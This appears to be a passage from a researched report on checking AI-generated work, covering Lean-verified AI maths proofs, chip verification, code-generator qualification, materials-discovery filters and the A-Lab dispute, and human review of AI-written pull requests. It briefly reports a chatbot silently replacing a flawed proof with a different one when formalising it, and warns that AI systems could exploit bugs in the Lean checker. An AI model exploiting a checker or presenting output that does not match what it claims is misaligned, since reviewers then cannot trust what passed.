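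Poor writing slowed readers further. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

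OpenAI handled its next results differently. On 26 October it announced three more, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve the hardest SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published the text and a Lean version. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, are leading the examination. If the result stands, there is a faster method for the worst cases of the kind of problem that equivalence checkers solve, though it might still be too slow for real circuits.

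The company has kept another of the three proofs private. It runs to 1,147 pages and concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Other mathematicians cannot check the claim until then.

### When the formal proof and the paper differ

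A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. On the day OpenAI released the manuscripts, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one.

They illustrate the difficulty with a small theorem. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factorisation. Lean accepted that proof, but it never checked the argument the user had supplied.

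The procedure makes this outcome likely. An AI system keeps revising the formal proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not compare the proof with the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, the system has to replace it with a different step before Lean will accept the proof.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's claim. Another estimate has a different bound and a substantially different derivation in Lean. The chatbot took about three minutes to point to each discrepancy, but Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

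The researchers do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate in new work, because nothing in Lean supports that estimate. The researchers therefore recommend that such papers go through the same peer review as any others.

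They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That is a worst-case result about all possible texts, and mathematicians resolve ordinary ambiguities every day. The discrepancies in an actual paper are better evidence of how often translation goes wrong, although two examples are too few to estimate a rate.

### What a proof depends on

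A formal proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. In chip design, for example, a queue could satisfy the property described earlier and still lose data. In mathematics, a formula copied exactly from a paper into Lean may mean something different, because subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. Zheng and colleagues warn that assertions, tests and proofs can all pass the available checks without capturing what the designers intended.

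A property can also hold vacuously, meaning the situation it describes never arises. For example, an engineer might assume that requests arrive only when a queue has room, but mistakenly also assume that the queue is always full. No request can then arrive, so a model checker will prove any property about what happens after one does. Engineers check for this by having the tool produce a run in which a request arrives and by adding a deliberate bug to see whether the proof fails, though neither check can reveal missing requirements.

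The trusted base is the software and assumptions that people have to accept without proof. For an equivalence check, it includes the part of the tool that reads the RTL. For a Lean proof, it includes the checker and the axioms, the statements that the proof may take for granted. An author can also leave a placeholder in an unfinished proof or slip in an extra axiom. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) worries that newcomers may trust an AI-written proof simply because it compiles, and recommends keeping theorem statements in separate files and using independent tools to check the finished proofs against them.

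The checker may also have faults. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved problems for testing AI systems, warns that Lean is still maturing and may contain obscure bugs that AI systems could exploit. A system that tries millions of variations until one passes is much more likely to hit such a bug than a person writing a proof by hand, even if nobody intended it to cheat. Running the proof through a second, separately written checker reduces this risk.

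Proofs about physical devices also depend on a model of the device. The original seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler, some hand-written low-level code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by extending the proof to the compiled program, and verified compilers offer another way to do this. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. RTL treats each signal as a clean 0 or 1, but real chips are affected by voltage drops, stray radiation and ageing transistors. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of certain memory chips could change bits in neighbouring rows. No proof about the memory's logic would have predicted this, because the logic doesn't model electrical effects between rows. Engineers therefore still test the first chips in the laboratory, even when they have proved the logic correct.

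## Reusing checked parts and trusting the generator

A formal proof covers every input, but someone has to state the properties and repeat the proof for each new design. Engineers can also reduce the number of checks by limiting what designers may build, so that one check on a part stays valid wherever the part appears. Or they can check a generator so thoroughly that they may skip some checks on its output.

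### Design rules that remove checks

Synthesis tools build netlists from standard cells, a library of perhaps a thousand small ready-made circuits such as gates and registers. The library's maker simulates each cell's electrical behaviour in detail, at several temperatures and voltages, and records the delays in a table. A chip with ten million gates uses each cell about 10,000 times on average, and nobody repeats the detailed simulation for each copy. In exchange for this reuse, designers give up some of the speed they could get by drawing transistors by hand.

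Synchronous clocking also restricts a design to make it easier to check. All the registers in a region store new values on the same clock tick, and signals may fluctuate between ticks as long as they settle before the next one. Engineers can therefore check what the logic computes separately from its delays.

The delay check is very fast. Suppose a signal passes through 40 stages between two registers and can take either of two routes at each. That makes 2^40 paths, about a trillion, but a program only has to keep the later of the two arrival times at each stage, which takes 40 comparisons and no test inputs. This works because designers aren't allowed to build a loop of logic without a register.

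The rule is harder to follow on large chips. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009) warned that synchronising a whole chip was becoming infeasible because of power limits and manufacturing variation. Engineers now divide chips into regions with separate clocks and have to use other methods to check every signal that crosses between regions.

### What reuse has gained

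A block that engineers have checked and that already works in a manufactured chip can serve the next team as a very large standard cell. The industry's forecasters credited reuse with much of the growth in design productivity, which they measured in logic gates per designer per year. The table gives four of the improvements they listed.

| Year | Improvement | Gain | Gates per designer-year afterwards |
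|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Reuse of blocks under 75,000 gates | 340% | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of blocks up to 1 million gates | 38.9% | 56,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 37.5% | 125,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of blocks over 1 million gates | 200% | 600,000 |

Multiplied together, the three reuse steps make designers about 18 times as productive, out of a 300-fold increase between 1990 and 2009.

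These are planning estimates more than measurements. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Design* (2003) forecast the 200% gain for 2007, and the 2009 edition repeats it unchanged. Both editions put average growth at 39.6% a year, although their tables imply about 30% up to 2003 and 35% up to 2009. A Japanese working group estimated that designers in 1999 produced 360,000 new gates a year or 720,000 reused ones, 6 to 12 times the roadmap's figure for that year. By that estimate, a reused gate takes half as much work as a new one, a much smaller saving than the 1997 entry suggests.

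Surveys confirm that reuse spread. Siemens' *The 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2013) found that the share of new logic in an average design was 34% lower than in 2007, and the share of blocks bought from outside was 69% higher. Teams also bought ready-made verification code, whose share of testbenches rose by 138% because suppliers could sell the same test code to everyone who used a standard interface. Drako's *New data from 372 engineers and managers surveyed on real IP reuse* (2013) reported that participants expected 68% of their designs, excluding memory, to be reused. Almost two-thirds of the reused portion came from their own companies. Drako's firm, IC Manage, sponsored the survey and sells software for managing design data.

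Licensed blocks earned $2.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 20.4% more than a year earlier, according to ESD Alliance's *Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue in Q2 2026* (2026). That was 39% of chip companies' spending on design software, blocks and services, and more than they spent on the category that includes simulators and synthesis tools. Spending is only a rough measure of how much of a chip is reused, because it can also rise when blocks cost more.

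Reuse seems to have helped designers more than verification engineers. Between 2007 and 2012, the share of new logic in designs fell by a third, but verification took up a growing share of project time. Designs were getting larger, and a team that buys a block still has to check how it works with the blocks around it.

### Checking blocks separately with contracts

Engineers can reduce that remaining work by writing a contract for each block. A contract states what the block's designers assume about its inputs and what they guarantee about its outputs if the assumptions hold.

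Suppose a memory block answers every request within 20 clock cycles, as long as no more than four requests are waiting. A processor never has more than two requests waiting, as long as answers arrive within 30 cycles. Each guarantee is stricter than the other block's assumption, so engineers can connect the blocks after comparing two pairs of numbers. If each block stores 30 bits, the pair has about 10^18 possible states, but each block checked separately has only about a billion.

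The argument can fail because each guarantee depends on the other. For example, a block that passes its input straight through meets the contract "if the input is always 0, the output is always 0". But two such blocks connected in a loop can carry a 1 forever without either breaking its contract.

The reasoning becomes sound if each block has a register that starts at 0 and passes its input on one clock tick later. Both outputs then start at 0, and if they are 0 through one tick, they are 0 at the next. Methods for combining contracts need such a delay or another argument that rules out the loop.

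Contracts are especially useful when a generator rewrites blocks often. A new version can replace an old one if it requires no additional assumptions and keeps all the old guarantees, so the team checks only the new block. The team still has to check anything the contract doesn't cover. Blocks also affect each other through heat, power supply and competition for shared memory, and few contracts describe all of these.

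### A correct part in the wrong rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight, because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. The official inquiry found that the guidance unit converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The Ariane 4 engineers had analysed this conversion and left it unprotected, partly to limit the computer's load. The number could never get that large on Ariane 4's flight path.

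Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4 but gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. As a result, a number conversion in that software failed and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, and the rocket tore apart. The failed conversion was part of a calculation that was useful only before lift-off.

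Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that the engineers should have written the limit into the software as a contract. That would have made the assumption visible, but someone would still have had to check it against Ariane 5's flight path. The inquiry found that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements, so a test against those requirements could not have revealed the problem. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that the software would work, but only on similar flight paths.

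### Qualifying a code generator

Aviation has detailed rules for trusting a generator. Regulators accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. It grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level D, where the effect would be minor. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools developers use.

A team needs to qualify a tool only if it uses the tool to skip or shorten a required activity without checking the tool's output. How strict the qualification must be depends on what could go wrong. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, sets out the tool qualification levels (TQLs) as follows, with TQL-1 the strictest.

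| What a faulty tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also relies on the tool to drop other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The gap between generators and checkers makes sense because a faulty generator can put a defect straight into the aircraft, while a faulty checker does harm only if it misses a defect already in the software.

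AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that the writers of DO-330 started from the text of DO-178, so qualifying a generator at TQL-1 resembles certifying flight software. The tool's developers have to write detailed requirements and test the tool against them. They also have to restrict the modelling language the tool accepts to a safe subset, according to the *Code Generation Whitepaper* from AdaCore, which sells such tools.

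Estimates for qualifying a generator often run to hundreds of hours per thousand lines of its code. At 300 hours, a generator of 100,000 lines would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 person-years. If checking ordinary Level A code takes as long per line, and the generator saves half of that work, it must produce about 200,000 lines before it saves as much work as its qualification took. Tool makers can spread the qualification work over many customers. Ansys, for example, sells its KCG generator together with the evidence needed to qualify it at TQL-1.

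In return, the team no longer has to review and test the generated source code separately. Engineers instead review the model, the diagram-like description that the tool turns into code. According to Ansys, they simulate the model against the higher-level requirements and measure how much of it their tests have exercised. They still have to test the finished program, and the time they save on reading code doesn't shorten the work of deciding whether the model is right.

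Another option is to leave the generator unqualified and qualify a program that checks its output. MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification* describes a tool that checks whether generated C code is equivalent to the model, provided the model uses only a restricted set of features. MathWorks claims in a workflow poster that this reduces manual code review as much as a qualified generator would. The checker needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5 qualification, even for Level A software. Chip companies do much the same when they run an equivalence checker after synthesis.

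### CompCert and Csmith

A qualified generator usually produces C code, which a compiler must then translate into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote a C compiler, CompCert, and proved most of it correct with a proof assistant. Under the theorem, any program CompCert produces behaves in a way that the C source allows. The theorem does not cover source code whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined, such as code that reads past the end of an array. CompCert may also stop with an error message instead of producing a program.

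Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert had taken about three person-years. The proof made up roughly three-quarters of its 42,000 lines, and the programs it compiled ran about 12% slower than those from a widely used compiler at its standard optimisation setting. The proof covers every program compiled with that version. In one step, CompCert also checks output instead of trusting the generator. An unproved routine decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a proved checker confirms that the choice is valid.

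Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah provided an independent test in 2011. Their program, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions, which should all have printed the same number. A mismatch meant that a compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

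Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. At first this included CompCert, but its wrong-code bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover, such as the front end that reads the source. The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs in the proved passes, the stages that optimise and translate the program. Leroy's team later extended the proof to more of the compiler.

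One remaining fault was at the boundary of the proof. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction with a number too large to fit, because the formal description of the processor omitted the limit. The next tool rejected the instruction, so the fault did no harm. Csmith's random programs use only part of the C language, but they exposed bugs in all the other compilers, so finding none in the proved passes is strong evidence that the proof worked.

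### Could a language model qualify?

To skip checks on designs from a language model, a company would have to show what these tool makers showed. The tool makers' products take precise inputs, and the rules for a correct output are complete. A language model's input is often an English request, so nobody can write a complete set of requirements to test it against. Its behaviour also depends on billions of learned numbers, and no engineer can trace a requirement to particular ones.

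A language model's output also varies. DO-178B, the earlier version of the aviation standard, allowed developers to qualify only tools that gave the same output for the same input in the same environment. An operator can make a language model repeatable by fixing its random choices, but a slightly reworded request may still produce a very different design.

Statistical testing doesn't give much assurance either. If 3,000 independent sample designs are all correct, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the generator's designs is faulty, for requests like the ones they tested. A chip with 100 such blocks could still have nearly a 10% chance of containing a faulty one.

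Finally, AI companies replace their models every few months, while 17 person-years of qualification would take a team of ten about 20 months. Evidence about one model does not automatically apply to the next. For a similar reason, European aviation guidance in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets conditions for carrying over existing development processes, such as earlier use on certified software of at least the same level, and a new model has no record of such use.

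Aviation authorities have so far said much more about AI that runs on aircraft than about AI that writes aircraft software. The FAA, the US regulator, published a roadmap in 2024 that recommends working within existing safety requirements, treating AI as a tool and assigning responsibility clearly. EASA, its European counterpart, opened a consultation in November 2025 on its first proposed guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to The Air Current, a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is developing a standard for machine learning in aviation products, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that regulators are adapting existing standards for AI and emphasising model validation and continuous monitoring.

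Engineers are still starting to use AI for certification work. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* lists a tool that helps with certification and compliance among the finalists for an award at an EASA conference. Being a finalist doesn't allow anyone to skip checks, so the existing tool rules remain the best guide. Under them, a team may let a language model draft Level A code without qualifying the model, as long as people and qualified tools do all the required checking, so only the drafting gets faster.

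The savings are larger if the language model works one step earlier. It can draft the input to a qualified generator, so engineers review a design model in a restricted language and the tool produces the code. It can also write the generator itself. If a 2,000-line script produces 1,000 similar interface blocks, engineers can check the script thoroughly and then test a few blocks at the extremes of its settings. They lose that advantage if they ask the language model for a new script every time.

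## Cheap filters before expensive physical tests

Proofs and trusted generators both need a precise statement of what a correct output looks like. A chemist searching for a better battery material has no such statement, because nobody knows whether a proposed crystal can exist until someone tries to make it. Physical trials are slow, so researchers run faster checks first and take only the candidates that pass into the laboratory.

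### How filters change the odds

Suppose a program proposes 10,000 candidates, and 100 of them are good. A filter that keeps 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones passes 90 good candidates and 495 bad ones. Only 15% of the 585 that pass are good, even though the filter classifies 95% of candidates correctly, because there were originally 99 bad candidates for every good one.

A second filter of the same quality as the first helps only to the extent that the two make different errors. The figures in the table are based on a cost of $1 per filter check and $1,000 per laboratory trial.

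| Filters | Candidates tried in the laboratory | Good ones among them | Share good | Cost per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | $100,000 |
| One | 585 | 90 | 15% | $6,600 |
| Two, with independent errors | 106 | 81 | 77% | $1,400 |
| Two, with identical errors | 585 | 90 | 15% | $6,600 |

Most pairs of filters fall between the last two rows. If the second filter passes half of the bad candidates that the first one let through, about 25% of the candidates that pass both are good. Two neural networks trained on the same database will probably make many of the same errors, so a cruder filter that uses different evidence may help more than a second network.

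The share of good candidates after filtering also depends on the share before it. If only one in 1,000 candidates from a faster program is good, fewer than 2% of those that pass the same single filter will be good.

A bad candidate that passes an early filter wastes one trial, but a good candidate that the filter rejects is lost, and nobody finds out unless the team also tries a few rejects at random. Early filters can be crude as long as the final test reliably catches the bad candidates they let through. If the final test also accepts 5% of bad candidates, 22% of the successes after one filter are false, compared with 83% without any filter.

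### Selecting for the filter's errors

Many filters give a score instead of a pass or fail, and researchers test the candidates with the highest scores. The score is a measurable proxy for the quality they want. Choosing the highest scores favours good candidates, but also those whose scores are too high by mistake.

In this example, the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the filter adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The table gives the average result for the top-scoring candidate.

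| Candidates searched | Top score | True quality of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A longer search still finds a better candidate here, but the score overstates its quality by more. Error accounts for e²/(e² + q²) of the winner's lead over the average score, where e is the standard deviation of the errors and q is that of true quality. If quality varies by 10% and the errors by 3%, that share is 8%. Once the search has narrowed to candidates whose quality varies by only 1%, it is 90%. A proxy that is good at finding the right region can therefore be nearly useless for choosing the best candidate within it.

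Rare, large errors do more damage. If a filter measures quality exactly but gives one candidate in 10,000 ten extra points, a team that tests the top 100 of 10,000 candidates wastes about one trial. In a search of a million, about 100 candidates get the extra points and take nearly all of the top 100 places, although on average they are no better than candidates picked at random. The best remedy is to retrain the filter on the trial results, including the top scorers that failed.

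### GNoME's predicted crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced results from GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a staged filter of this kind that it built for inorganic crystals. GNoME searches for stable crystals, whose atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into a combination of other materials. The most stable materials form a boundary called the convex hull. Chemists estimate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics that takes far more computing than a neural network's prediction.

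Slides by Aykol (2024) of DeepMind list the stages as proposals, pre-processing, filtering by a neural network and confirmation by DFT. Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, a summary of the DeepMind paper, explains that the developers add the DFT results to the training data and periodically retrain the network. The network can then learn from its own false positives, as measured by DFT.

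DeepMind's paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reports 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. Only 381,000 remained stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another. The new crystals displaced at least 5,000 materials that databases had listed as stable, and later discoveries could displace them in the same way. The announcement by Merchant and Cubuk (2023), *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, rounds the 381,000 to 380,000.

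All of these figures come from calculation. *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a self-published Japanese book on autonomous science, reports that other laboratories have made 736 of the predicted structures, about one in 500 of the stable ones. These confirm that some predictions are right, but one in 500 is not a success rate, because the laboratories worked independently of GNoME and nobody has tried to make most of the other structures.

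### The A-Lab's 41 materials

On the day of DeepMind's announcement, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, published results from A-Lab, a robot laboratory meant to speed up the trials. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days.

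The targets had passed several filters. The team started with Materials Project compounds that DFT predicted to be stable or nearly stable and that were missing from the main database of known crystals. It removed compounds with rare, toxic or radioactive elements, and any whose composition appeared in a handbook or a large collection of published recipes. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were predicted to survive in air. From these, the team chose compounds with readily available ingredients. It used DeepMind's data only to cross-check stability, so the A-Lab's results do not measure how many of GNoME's crystals chemists could make.

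For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. Software then estimated what the powder contained. If the target made up less than half of it, an algorithm chose new ingredients or temperatures.

Making the materials was much harder than the success rate suggests, as only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. A compound's calculated stability had no clear relationship with whether the A-Lab could make it. The targets were all stable or close to it, so this may be another case of a proxy failing to distinguish between similar candidates, and stability calculations may still help rule out hopeless ones.

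Of the targets that the laboratory failed to make, 11 reacted too slowly, and three probably had errors in their calculated stability. Even a laboratory that handled 57 targets every 17 days would need more than 300 years to try to make all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals.

### What the X-rays could not distinguish

The A-Lab's final test was X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The software adjusts a mixture of candidate structures until their calculated pattern fits the measured one. Different materials can have almost the same pattern, so a good fit does not prove that the powder contains the target.

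Chemists at Princeton University and University College London examined the published patterns. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials at all. They covered 43 compounds, including two that the Berkeley team had made with human help, and classed 36 of these as claimed successes and seven as partial ones. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36:

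| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound is already known | 3 |

The most common problem came from how databases describe crystals. In the predicted form of Mg3NiO4, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions. In real samples the two often share positions at random, and chemists have studied such mixtures of magnesium and nickel oxide for many years. The ordered form would produce extra diffraction peaks, including one at about 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's pattern has none there. Five other products were probably variants of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians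 used.

The Materials Project represents all its compounds as ordered, and the A-Lab trained its X-ray software partly on simulated patterns of the predicted structures. The software could therefore recognise the target without reliably ruling out a disordered compound with a similar pattern. The assumption of order produced the false candidates and also weakened the test of them, so this common-mode error could go undetected.

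Leeman and colleagues argued that a laboratory should try to explain its measurements with known materials before it claims a new one. This makes sense because familiar compounds form far more often than new ones, so most claims of a new compound that pass a weak test will be wrong. They had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs and did not call their own fits definitive, but missing peaks such as the one for Mg3NiO4 are still hard to dismiss.

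### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, had replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he presented further data that he said confirmed the compounds, agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

The researchers did not publish a formal *Author Correction* until January 2026. In it, they explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed the software's results for 36 of the 40 reported successes, but could not confirm the other four with X-rays alone. They also removed one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*,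 gives a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%.

In the correction, the Berkeley team largely concedes the point about novelty. The two groups still disagree about identification, partly because they count differently. The Berkeley team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas its critics say many of these versions were already known. The 36 compounds in the correction are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues counted. The reanalysis is stronger evidence than the original claim, because the team checked whether known materials could explain each pattern and outside reviewers assessed the work. It supports the claim that a robot can often make a chosen compound, but not the claim that the robot discovered 36 new ones.

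A fast filter could have flagged these claims early. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* (2025) describes a program that compares the geometry of crystals. Within seconds, it found close matches for all 43 products in the database of known crystals, including two with the same composition. A close match does not prove that two materials are the same, but chemists can use it to decide which claims to check more carefully.

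### Confirmation rates since 2025

Later results cover individual cases and don't give an overall rate for materials that AI systems propose. In January 2025, Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft published MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties. Their partners made one of its proposals, a tantalum chromium oxide. Its resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, below the target of 200, and its tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered. Later that year, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in a preprint that the material was a disordered oxide known since 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, this was the same mistake the A-Lab made most often.

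Protein designers have better numbers, because labs can quickly measure whether a designed protein binds its target. In 2023 Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues reported that they raised their success rate nearly tenfold by keeping only designs that AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure predictor, or a similar program predicted would fold and bind as intended. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported that 10% to 100% of the designs they tested from their program BindCraft bound, depending on the target.

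BindCraft designs proteins with one version of AlphaFold and checks them with another that was trained only on single proteins, which reduces the chance that both make the same error. Its success rates apply only to designs that passed the filters, so they correspond to the 15% and 77% in the first table, not the 1%. A useful drug also needs properties other than binding.

Some laboratories are making the trials faster. Asharq Al-Awsat reported on PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. By comparison, the A-Lab averaged about 21 recipes a day. PoLARIS mixes ingredients in tiny flowing droplets and measures brightness directly, so it doesn't have to guess a structure from X-rays. It searches for better recipes within a family that scientists chose, which is easier than finding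 new materials.

Far more designs are still proposed than tested. Radical AI, where Ceder is chief science officer, screens billions of compositions by computer and makes and measures more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). At that rate it would test fewer than one in 100,000 of those compositions in a year. The same article repeats a claim that researchers with AI make 44% more material discoveries. The same figure appears in a 2024 working paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in that paper's data.

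### Fast stand-ins for slow chip simulation

Chip designers face a milder version of the problem when they search for a faster processor or a better layout. Simulating one candidate in detail can take hours, so *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, proposes a hierarchy of approximate checkers. Fast checkers would guide the generator and discard weak designs, and slow simulators would examine only the designs that remain.

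The best support comes from surrogates, programs that predict a slow simulator's results. One of them, Concorde, combines simple formulas for the limits on a processor's speed with a small neural network. Its developers reported in 2025 that it was more than 100,000 times faster than a detailed simulator, with an average error of about 2%. A team could therefore screen 100 million designs in the computer time needed for 1,000 detailed simulations.

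Tschand and colleagues suggest using such predictors as the reward for training a generator. That would push the generator much harder towards designs that the predictor overrates. A 2% error hardly matters when designs differ by 20%, but it can change which design ranks first when they differ by 1%. Sending the top few hundred designs to the slow simulator and retraining the predictor on the results is safer than trusting the predictor's first choice.

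For decades, layout tools have estimated wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around the points that each wire must connect and adding up half of each rectangle's perimeter. The estimate is quick to compute, but it leaves out congestion, signal timing and the power supply. Tschand and colleagues point out that a better score on this measure does not guarantee that a layout will meet its timing or power requirements. They favour benchmarks such as ChiPBench, which takes each layout through the rest of the design process and measures the speed, power and area of the result.

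These surrogates predict how fast or how large a design will be. No comparable surrogate exists for correctness, because a design that fails on one input in a billion looks almost exactly like one that never fails. For RTL, Tschand and colleagues instead describe checking in layers, starting with syntax, then simulation, then formal verification where necessary. The early layers save time by removing broken designs, but they give little evidence that the remaining designs are correct, so those designs still need the same sign-off as before.

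The hierarchy would also need rules for when to send a design to a slower checker, and surrogates that include an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Tschand and colleagues treat both as open problems. They found that systems with separate generators and checkers were still largely research prototypes, so the case for the full hierarchy is based on how well its separate parts perform.

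## Rationing human review of AI-written software

Software teams already use the fast generators that chip designers are only starting to adopt, but a colleague often still checks the code. A developer proposes changes to a program by opening a pull request, which another developer reads and approves before merging it into the shared code. AI tools can now write entire pull requests, so teams have had to decide which ones people will still read.

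### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests per month before the announcement and 44.3 at the end of the study period, 2.09 times as many.

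AI tools probably caused only part of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had made each developer about 1.46 times as productive by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate could be due to chance.

Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, because it had no limits on AI spending and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which again could be chance. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

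The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which rules out splitting work into smaller pieces, the simplest way to game a public target. People could still have gamed it in other ways, because longer code isn't necessarily more useful.

### What happened to the reviewers

Because more developers were active too, the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

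| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, so the company now handled almost as many without human review as it had once handled in total.

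The number of pull requests that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load probably did not read everything as carefully as before, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% includes time spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

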